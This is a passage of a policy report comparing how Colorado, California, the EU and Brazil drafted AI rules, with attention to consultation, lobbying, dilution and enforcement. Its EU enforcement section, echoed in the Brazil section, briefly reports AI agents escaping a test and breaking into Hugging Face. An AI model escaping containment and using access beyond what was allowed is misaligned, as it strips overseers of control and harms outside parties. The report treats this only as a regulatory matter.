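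Ordinary people could also contact their representatives or speak at a legislative hearing, as with any other bill, though in Colorado they had very little time to do so. Unlike Taiwan's assembly, none of these processes gathered the views of a cross-section of residents. The advocates may have represented residents' interests well, but residents had not chosen them.

SB 53 gives the public a small role after adoption. Anyone can report a serious incident involving a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on which companies the law should cover, after consulting academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. The law does not require it to consult ordinary residents.

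The two cases are therefore weak evidence for or against public participation. Colorado does allow a limited comparison between open and closed negotiation, because it tried both on the same law. The task force published its papers and failed to agree. The governor's group, which included some of the same organisations, reached an agreement after meeting "behind closed doors", according to the law firm Clark Hill.

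Critics of participation could reasonably argue that privacy helped the governor's group succeed, because trade associations and civil-rights groups can make concessions more easily when their members aren't watching. But privacy wasn't the only reason. The group also started later, after a year of argument had made each side's limits clear. It faced a firmer deadline, and its job was easier once it stopped trying to preserve the duty of care.

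### Why the second bills passed

Dilution, the weakening of duties to win agreement, explains a good deal of what happened in both states. Colorado's task force had hoped for "creative solutions" to the disputes it could not settle, but most of them ended closer to the industry's position in the law that passed 15 months later. Members had disagreed about whether to keep the duty of care, whether to give companies time to correct violations, and how to handle appeals and trade secrets. The new law removes the duty of care, gives companies 60 days to correct violations, limits human review to what is commercially reasonable, and does not make companies disclose trade secrets.

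The new law kept the two duties that mattered most to its sponsor, Rodriguez, who told The Colorado Sun in March 2026 that his "core values" were telling people about a decision and giving them a chance to correct it. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he called the earlier law "pretty aggressive". Other supporters were less satisfied. One legislator, quoted in The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*, voted yes "because some regulation is better than none" but thought Coloradans deserved much stronger protection.

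The evidence of dilution in California is more direct, because the committee's analysis says the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". In 2025, legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

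The main alternative explanation is that consultation produced better bills. In California the experts influenced SB 53, which follows their advice on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. But legislators went against the experts' report on two important points. They removed the audits, although the report favoured independent evaluation. They also kept a revenue threshold and raised it, although the report cautioned against choosing which developers to regulate by company size. Business groups that wanted further changes quoted that warning against the bill. If the experts' advice had been the main reason for the bill's success, departing from it should have been harder.

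The report may have mattered more politically than technically. SB 1047 had already passed the legislature, so the obstacle was Newsom's veto. He had asked for a law based on expert advice and had chosen the experts, so he would have found it awkward to refuse again when Wiener brought back a bill that drew on their report. Ireland's assembly seems to have given politicians similar political cover, though it was made up of randomly chosen citizens instead of specialists.

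Colorado's working group probably did something similar for legislators. They had failed to amend the law in two sessions, then passed a long replacement almost unanimously within two weeks. A framework endorsed by both business and consumer groups made this much easier. Consultation alone had not produced a settlement, though it had been going on since 2024. The Sum & Substance reported that TechNet, an industry group, had worked with the sponsors on amendments to the original bill, and talks continued in the task force and the special session.

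Pressure from industry helps explain why those earlier talks failed. Tompson found that negotiations with unions and employers worked best when the government could credibly threaten to act alone. Colorado gave up most of that advantage 27 days after the signing, when its leaders promised to rewrite the law and suggested they might delay it. Companies that expected the law to be weakened had little reason to compromise, and the August delay would have strengthened that expectation.

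Companies could also threaten to leave the state. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that critics blamed the law when the data company Palantir announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Palantir may have had other reasons, but legislators could not rule out that the law would lead other companies to leave.

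In California the industry was divided over SB 53. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Some people who had opposed SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced. After Newsom signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Trade associations that count some of these companies as members had urged Newsom to veto it, so the companies could sound cooperative while their associations opposed the bill.

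### The threat from Washington

Another possible explanation is that both states feared federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, but Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring it back. In Colorado, Polis supported the ban, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC, while Weiser wrote to Congress to oppose it.

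President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to penalise states that regulated AI. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that his administration considered too burdensome. *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, notes that the order also involved naming those laws and cutting funds to the states that had passed them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court might block one if the Justice Department sues.

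The dates limit how much of Colorado's retreat this could explain. Polis had asked for changes in May 2024, before Trump returned to office. His working group first met in October 2025, two months before the executive order, and published its framework three weeks before xAI sued. The framework had already dropped the audit requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). The lawsuit therefore cannot have caused those cuts, although it may have persuaded legislators to pass the bill before the session ended. The December order could have had more influence on the content, because consumer groups may have decided that a weaker law was better than one the federal government was likely to attack.

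California passed a new law despite the threat, and Wiener's bill included a provision for future federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can declare that a federal standard is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with the federal standard instead. This may have made the bill easier for companies to accept. OpenAI's favourable comment was specifically about "harmonization with the federal government".

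Dilution seems to be the best single explanation for why both second bills passed, and industry pressure probably determined much of what was cut. The working groups made it easier for politicians to agree, and the federal threat made delay look riskier in Colorado. But all four factors pushed towards a narrower law, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much each one mattered. A state that held the same kind of consultation but kept its bill's original duties would be a better test.

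It is also hard to say whether the public prefers the narrower laws. The 18 representatives in Colorado were unanimous, but that is evidence only of their own views and those of their organisations. Tran cites polling that found most Americans favour stronger regulation of AI, and one survey in which more people worried about too little regulation than too much. People with these views might well have preferred the first bill in either state.

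### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original start date and more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first law. Weiser has to finish the detailed rules by then. He is about to leave office because of term limits, so his successor will do most of the enforcing.

The federal case could delay that enforcement further. The April order covers both the original law and its replacement. As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, the order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. Companies might therefore escape penalties for anything they do before that date, even if the state wins.

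The law firms give different accounts of xAI's deadline for making the request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, four weeks after Polis signed the bill. McDermott's account can be read as letting xAI wait until the attorney general finishes the rules, which could postpone a decision well into 2027. In May, McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law. EPIC thought that removing the duty to prevent discrimination might leave them with little to challenge. If so, weakening the law may have helped it survive in court as well as in the legislature.

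The 2024 law did badly on all four measures of durability. It remained law for just under two years, did not take effect on schedule, lost most of its main duties and was never enforced. It is too early to judge the 2026 law on timing or enforcement.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after Newsom signed it. California's attorney general can seek fines, but outsiders will struggle to judge how well the law is working until at least 2027. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymized summaries of incident reports, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. A low number of reported incidents could mean that frontier models had caused little harm, that developers had failed to report it, or that the narrower definition had excluded most of what went wrong.

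## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union (EU) invited nearly 1,000 people to help turn part of its AI law into practical instructions for companies that develop general-purpose models. Both of Colorado's groups were far smaller. The EU also held separate meetings with those companies, and critics still disagree about who had too much influence.

### What the code does

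The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns "high-risk" systems, a category much like the one in Colorado's first law. Its separate rules for general-purpose models were not in the original 2021 proposal, which came before ChatGPT. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, legislators added them "at the last minute" and left much of the detail to later documents.

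Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Providers of models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act generally puts a model in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's bills.

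The code of practice turns these duties into 12 commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. A provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while one that doesn't has to show this another way, which may take more work.

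In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024), the EU's executive, said that providers could use the code as evidence that they complied, but that a legal presumption of compliance would come only with an official technical standard. MediaLaws, however, says that signing the code creates this presumption.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with systemic risks.

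| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the opening meeting online |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, after 354 written comments |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, about three weeks later than planned |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |

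The experts wrote every draft. Participants could answer polls during online meetings, submit questions, comment in writing or apply to speak. MediaLaws reports that each working group had about 300 members and only ten could speak at a meeting. Unlike EPA's negotiators, the participants did not have to agree on a text, so none could block it.

The AI Office also invited companies that develop the models to workshops with the chairs at each stage, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to them. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that everyone would receive the minutes. But participants said they never did, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only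 after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

The final code came out 69 days after the legal deadline, but this overrun happened after the open part of the process had ended. Participants' last written comments were due on 30 March, more than a month before the deadline, and the chairs then finished the text in private. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that during this period the Commission met separately with a few leading US companies and showed the latest version only to them. (Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission.) The overrun is therefore weak evidence that wide consultation causes delay, although the chairs may have needed some of the time to deal with heavy criticism of the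 third draft.

Even with the delay, less than a year passed between the call for participants and the final code. EPA's negotiated rules took almost three times as long, but they were binding.

### How two opposite complaints can both be right

EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a statement by a network of pro-democracy organisations, objects that only 11% of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry. Two lawyers, Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, argued on the website of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that model providers should have had more say because they understood the technology and would have to follow the code. They calculated that providers made up only about 4% of participants.

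These figures are compatible because most of industry does not develop general-purpose models. Out of 1,000 participants, about 110 would be from civil society, 40 from model providers and well over 400 from other businesses. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, for example, is part of industry but may want the provider to disclose more about the model and take more responsibility for it. Industry participants therefore did not all favour a weaker code.

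The providers' share also depends on what is counted. Corporate Europe Observatory says that nearly 400 organisations took part and that 15 US firms made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops. That implies a little over 30 providers, or about 8% of the organisations.

But there was no vote, so these shares mattered less than access to the drafters. Providers had few seats in the large meetings but much better access outside them. They also had more staff, while civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. One participant from a non-profit said large technology companies had bigger policy teams than all the civil society organisations combined.

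The Act gives providers a larger role than other groups. The AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses "may support the process". The drafting process was an unusually large stakeholder consultation, but members of the public had no direct role because the meetings were open only to eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August 2024.

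MediaLaws argues that the drafting process was too unequal to be expected to earn lasting public trust. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) argues that the Commission mostly managed the drafting well but became much less open around the time of the third draft. Neither source asked the public, so we don't know whether the consultation made anyone more willing to accept the code.

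### Three provisions that changed

#### Discrimination

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in confidential papers, using identical wording, for it to become optional. In the third draft it did. Providers would have to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. (Torchio and Goodger date this change to the second draft, but the companies would hardly have asked for something they already had.)

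The order of events suggests that the companies got their way, but the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, but much simpler software can also discriminate.

Civil society organisations protested, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission. The final code then dropped the optional category. It names four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always assess:

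- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Campaigners won this general duty, but discrimination is still not one of the four named risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and notes that the named risks hardly touch on fundamental rights.

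#### Copyright

One non-profit participant said the industry fought hardest over copyright. The early drafts would have required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would force them to prove they had not broken the law. The third draft only required providers to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about such datasets. A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright also became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement.

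The final code requires providers to avoid known piracy websites and respect machine-readable requests not to copy a site. Torchio and Goodger point out that these measures mainly cover web crawling, in which software copies pages automatically. They don't cover other sources, such as material users post on a company's own platform. Writers' organisations had wanted a full list of the works used in training, which would have let them check whether companies had respected their refusals.

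#### Outside testing and whistleblowers

Companies also resisted outside testing, but it stayed in the final code. Independent evaluators must be able to assess a new model with systemic risk, unless it is about as safe as one that already complies.

The code's protection for whistleblowers was removed between the third draft and the final text, when ordinary participants could no longer comment. It is unclear who asked for the removal. The AI Office has since opened a secure reporting channel for whistleblowers, which partly makes up for the loss.

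Much of this evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and published its investigation before the final code appeared. Its comparison of lobbying papers with the drafts is still more informative than the official record of most consultations. The third draft moved toward what Google and Microsoft had asked for on discrimination and copyright.

### Who signed and who refused

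Providers could also refuse to sign, which gave them a kind of bargaining power nobody else had. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials began to judge the code by whether large US companies would sign it, which let those companies demand concessions. Civil society groups could walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, but the Commission could publish the code without them. Other groups stayed because they feared leaving would make the text even weaker.

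The Commission also had a threat, because the Act allowed it to impose common rules if the code was not ready or not good enough by 2 August 2025. Tompson found this kind of threat useful in negotiations. But in February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", which probably made the Commission's threat less convincing.

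The table combines the signatories listed in September 2026 by the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with Meta's refusal.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 smaller or more specialised firms |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

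DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta threatened in February 2025 not to sign the code without significant changes. A day after the final version appeared, it said it was still deciding, and then it refused. The Act's duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs, so EPD's complaint that Meta can opt out "without consequence" is legally wrong, but any practical consequence depends on enforcement. Models already on the market before August 2025, including Meta's, have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

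The list of signatories has also shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 in the first group. A year later, there were 21 full signatories and xAI. At least one small company, Accexible, was listed in April 2026 but not in September. The seven companies that Euronews named, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were all still listed.

### Why the high-risk rules were delayed

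In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The final version postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

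Supporters of participation might credit the consultation on the code for this difference. Other parts of the Act suggest a different explanation.

| Part of the Act | Guidance available by the start date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Code of practice | Began on time in August 2025 |
| Labels for AI-generated content | A separate code with over 180 signatories | Began in August 2026 |
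| High-risk systems | Technical standards unfinished | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | Draft guidelines, still open to comment | Began on time in December 2026 |

The Omnibus added the ban, which took effect on schedule, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Comments on how to interpret the ban were due five weeks later. A simple rule with broad support can evidently take effect on time without a long consultation.

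The high-risk rules depended on technical standards from two private European bodies, and Torchio and Goodger expected the standards to take up to three years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's proposal tied the delay to whether those standards were ready. A news report in May 2025 suggested that the Commission might pause the Act, but officials had considered a pause only if the standards ran into trouble.

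The code filled the same gap for general-purpose models, so it probably helped those rules begin on time. But companies needed clear instructions, and a small group of officials could have written them under the Act's fallback.

Lobbying is another possible explanation for the delay. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Omnibus proposals with the positions of large technology companies. However, these companies had also fought the rules on general-purpose models, with help from the US government, and those rules still went ahead. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code, and Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the mission pressed for a pause in carrying out the Act.

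Lobbying could still have contributed. The companies had already weakened the code, so they may have had less reason to keep fighting the rules behind it. The high-risk rules also affect many more organisations, including employers, banks and hospitals, so more had reason to ask for extra time.

The fact that the code is voluntary explains less, because the AI Act duties that took effect in August 2025 bind every provider, whether or not it signs. Making the code voluntary may have reduced opposition a little, since a company that disliked it could decline to sign.

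Missing standards therefore seem the best explanation for the delay, with lobbying a plausible second cause. A supporter of participation could reply that comments from so many people made the code better, or more acceptable to companies. To test that, we would need to know how companies would have reacted to rules the Commission wrote alone.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, that maximum is far more than California's $1 million per violation.

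The AI Office prefers to begin with private technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This makes its work hard to judge from outside, because a company might change its practices without any public record.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who saw the process at first hand. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about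 copyright and training data. The safety questions covered outside testing, one of the requirements that had survived the industry's objections.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported similar incidents. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions while it was still analysing the replies to its August requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and mentioned formal investigations only as a possible next step.

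It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents like these, in which a model escapes while its developer is still testing it (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Torchio and Goodger had pointed out a related weakness in the code a year earlier. Signatories must report serious incidents promptly, but they need not give regulators a full report on a model until they release it. Torchio and Goodger wanted interim reports before release and suggested adding them when the AI Office reviews the code, by 2027 at the latest.

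The AI Office may also be understaffed. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

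## Brazil's AI bill and its earlier internet law

Many governments outside Europe look to the EU's AI Act when they draft their own AI laws. If domestic ownership makes rules last, a law adapted from the Act should be less durable than one a country designs itself. Brazil has tried something close to both approaches. Its 2014 internet law came out of a domestic public consultation, while the AI bill now in its Congress takes much of its structure from Europe.

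### Whether copied laws work worse

The best-known statistical evidence on copied law is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard. It covers 49 countries, most of which took their basic legal codes from abroad, through colonisation or by choice. It also measures how well each legal system worked, by combining ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts.

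A country that borrowed foreign law counted as receptive if it had adapted the law to local conditions, or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Legal systems worked better in receptive countries than in unreceptive ones. Receptivity also predicted performance better than the law's origin (English, French, German or Scandinavian) did.

The main objection is that receptivity may simply coincide with other advantages. Settlers who knew English law also brought money, schooling and political institutions, and any of these could explain why Australia's courts work well. Berkowitz and colleagues also had to judge how far each country had adapted its codes, and knowing which countries had ended up with good courts could have biased their judgments. People who rated the ownership of World Bank reforms had the same problem.

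The study compares whole legal systems, many of them over a century old, so it is weak evidence about a single statute. But it suggests that whether a law came from abroad matters less than how much the adopting country changed it.

### What the AI bill takes from Europe

Brazil's Senate passed the bill, number 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 after almost 200 amendments and a deal between the parties (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The table compares the European rules with the bill as described just before the Senate's vote in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024).

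| Subject | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring and most live facial recognition by police, among others | A similar list, plus autonomous weapons |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, welfare, policing, migration and others | A similar list, which also names self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis |
| Rights of people affected by high-risk AI | Explanation of a decision | Explanation, challenge and human review |
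| Copyright | Summary of training material, and respect for owners' refusals | The same, plus payment to rights holders |
| Supervision | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | Data protection authority coordinates existing regulators |

The framework is European, but Brazil added a good deal to it, and the biggest addition is the payment to rights holders. The extra rights are only partly new, because European data protection law already gives people similar ones when a decision is fully automated. The European AI Office supervises only part of the EU's AI Act, so Zanatta and Rielli overstate the difference when they contrast Brazil's network of regulators with a centralised European model.

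Brazil looks like a receptive borrower by the standard of Berkowitz and colleagues. It has adapted the text, and its lawyers and officials already know many of the ideas because the country has had a data protection law much like Europe's since 2018. The transplant study therefore gives little reason to expect this bill to fail.

### The Marco Civil

The Marco Civil da Internet, or civil framework for the internet, began partly as a reaction to a bill that would have criminalized many ordinary online activities. In October 2009 the Ministry of Justice and a law school in Rio de Janeiro asked the public online what principles an internet law should contain. They used the answers to write a draft, which people could comment on article by article in April and May 2010. The two rounds drew more than 2,000 contributions.

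Those comments changed at least one important provision. The draft made a website liable for a user's illegal post if it left the post up after receiving a complaint. Many commenters feared that sites would delete whatever anyone complained about. The ministry rewrote the provision so that a site would normally be liable only if it disobeyed a court order, and this became Article 19 of the law.

About 54 months passed between the start of the consultation and the president's signature on 23 April 2014. The consultation took seven months, the government then spent over a year preparing the bill, and Congress took another 32 months. Telecoms companies fought the bill's rule on net neutrality, which requires them to treat all internet traffic equally, and the Chamber repeatedly postponed its vote. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff,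 she gave the bill urgent status and it began to move again. To win votes, her government dropped a plan to make companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil.

Brazil's internet law has lasted well by most measures. It took effect two months after President Dilma Rousseff signed it, although the detailed rules on net neutrality came only in a 2016 decree. Judges enforced the law, sometimes bluntly, and cited it when they blocked WhatsApp nationwide for refusing to hand over data. In 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro issued an order amending the law to restrict how platforms moderate content, but Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, sent the order back.

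Article 19 remained fully in force until 26 June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled by 8 votes to 3 that it was partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights too little protection. Platforms can now be liable for most kinds of illegal content if they leave it up after a complaint. They have stricter duties for paid advertisements and for the most serious content, such as child sexual abuse material. The court-order rule still applies to defamation and private messages. Congress can replace these rules with a new law.

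The court therefore cut back the provision that participants had most clearly shaped and replaced it with something close to the draft they had rejected in 2010. Article 19 had lasted eleven years, which is a long time for an internet rule, but it protected some of the world's richest companies from lawsuits, so it would have had strong defenders whatever process Brazil had used to write it. Net neutrality is better evidence for supporters of participation because it had wealthy opponents from the beginning, although internet companies that depended on equal treatment had a commercial reason to defend it.

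### How the Senate weakened the AI bill

In 2021 the Chamber passed a short AI bill that consisted mostly of principles. The Senate did not accept it, and in 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to help write a substitute for several pending AI bills, according to a Senate committee transcript. The 18 jurists heard dozens of specialists and received about 100 written submissions. Pacheco introduced their text as a bill in May 2023. The wider public had a much smaller role in this process than in the drafting of the Marco Civil.

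A Senate committee planned to vote on the bill before the winter recess in July 2024. According to Congresso em Foco, the vote was delayed because businesses and large technology companies objected to the text, and the senator in charge of the bill, Eduardo Gomes, then changed provisions that would have cost businesses money. Brasil de Fato named Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry among the opponents. The committee held hearings during the delay, including one in September on self-regulation, listed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024). That hearing came after the missed July target, so it cannot have caused the original delay.

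| Provision | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|
| One central authority to enforce the law | Replaced by a network of regulators |
| Limits on mass layoffs linked to AI | Removed |
| Workers' right to take part in impact assessments | Removed |
| Duty on developers of generative AI to find and reduce foreseeable risks before sale | Removed |
| Danger to democracy or accurate information as a reason to add new high-risk uses | Removed |
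| Impact assessments for high-risk systems | Kept |
| Explanation, challenge and human review | Kept |
| Payment to copyright holders | Kept |

Zanatta and Rielli report that Gomes removed the worker protections in response to requests from the industry confederation. He said the changes on democracy and information were needed to protect free expression. An opinion piece in Brasil de Fato accused the federal government of helping to dismantle the bill, even though President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just called for AI governance at a G20 summit.

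The dropped duty on generative AI matters most for frontier models, although developers of general-purpose systems would still have to assess risks and document their work. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, if developers obey consumer, environmental and data protection law. So the bill might not cover an escape during testing, like the one from OpenAI in July 2026.

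Unions and artists both campaigned to protect their interests. The unions lost their specific protections and got a promise of guidelines instead, but the artists, who included the singers Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres, kept their right to payment after a senator tried to remove the whole section on copyright. Their fame probably helped. It may also have helped that the cost would fall on AI developers, many of them foreign, whereas the worker protections would have bound Brazilian employers in every industry.

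Over 35,000 people also registered support for the bill on the Congress's website. Zanatta and Rielli think this mobilisation strengthened the legitimacy of the senators who wanted to pass it. But that is only about one Brazilian in 6,000, and their support does not show whether the bill's opponents would accept it. Zanatta and Rielli are also not neutral, because their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had helped with the jurists' draft. In November it warned that senators were diluting the bill, and in December it welcomed the final text and asked the Chamber to pass it without further changes.

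### The Chamber's missing text

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee and named Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur, the deputy who writes the committee's version. The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

Officials, companies and academics asked for changes to the bill at the hearing on 16 September, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarise for the committee in *Informação Técnica*. IBM's representative wanted clearer criteria for high-risk systems and lighter duties on open models. The head of a telecoms association asked the committee to exclude his industry from the law. Dora Kaufman, a researcher on the social effects of AI, warned that the copyright articles could kill generative AI in Brazil. She also wanted each industry's regulators to take the lead, and believed earlier hearings had produced a consensus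 on this.

On 10 December 2025, a year after the Senate's vote, 49 organisations published a letter asking Ribeiro to release his text and give them time to study it. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) also says that the first hearing with outside speakers had included one woman, one person from a civil society organisation and no Black or Indigenous people. The organisations praised the Chamber for holding a debate but wanted a more balanced group of speakers.

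They may have been asking for something that did not exist. Six months later the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, said Ribeiro was still writing his report. Even so, Ribeiro was telling journalists about important changes before the public could read any wording. In August 2025 he planned to keep the Senate's risk levels, according to Tele.Síntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData e votar texto* (2025). By May 2026 he intended to remove them and let regulators decide which systems were high-risk, arguing that a technology that is dangerous today may be safe tomorrow (Folha de Pernambuco, *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*).

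The hearings may have persuaded Ribeiro, since the new plan resembles what Kaufman and others had asked for. But businesses had also wanted existing regulators to take charge since at least 2024. Unless he publishes his drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether he was following the hearings, the lobbyists or his own judgement.

The Chamber repeatedly postponed the bill. Motta and Ribeiro agreed on a committee report for 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May, but missed both dates. On 28 May, Motta promised the report for 9 June, but said some people wanted to leave the subject until 2027 (TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*). On 9 June he postponed it again, pending talks with the Senate. In August there was still no date. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an automated report that cites the Chamber's own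 records, found no committee report and no scheduled vote as of 5 November.

### What caused the delay

By that November date, the bill had spent 598 days in the Chamber.

| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 20 May 2025 | 64 | Setting up the committee |
| 20 May to 30 September 2025 | 133 | Public hearings |
| 30 September 2025 to 5 November 2026 | 401 | Waiting for the rapporteur's text |

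The hearings took up just over a fifth of the time, and the committee held a few more events, such as a seminar in Fortaleza in November 2025. Participation could still have delayed the bill indirectly by giving Ribeiro more demands to reconcile, but most of the demands came from organised groups that would have lobbied deputies even without hearings. The Marco Civil also had a fairly short consultation and a long wait in Congress.

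Lobbying clearly delayed the Senate vote on the bill, which did not take place until Gomes had made concessions. The evidence that lobbying also delayed the bill in the Chamber is more circumstantial. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Ribeiro also handled a bill giving data centres tax breaks worth an estimated R$7.2 billion, and that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft at public expense. The director of Sleeping Giants Brasil, a campaign group that had signed the December letter, accused him of hollowing out AI regulation. Motta described Ribeiro's travels as a way to learn how other countries regulate AI. None of this shows that a company asked for the bill to be stalled, though companies that dislike the Senate's text benefit from the delay.

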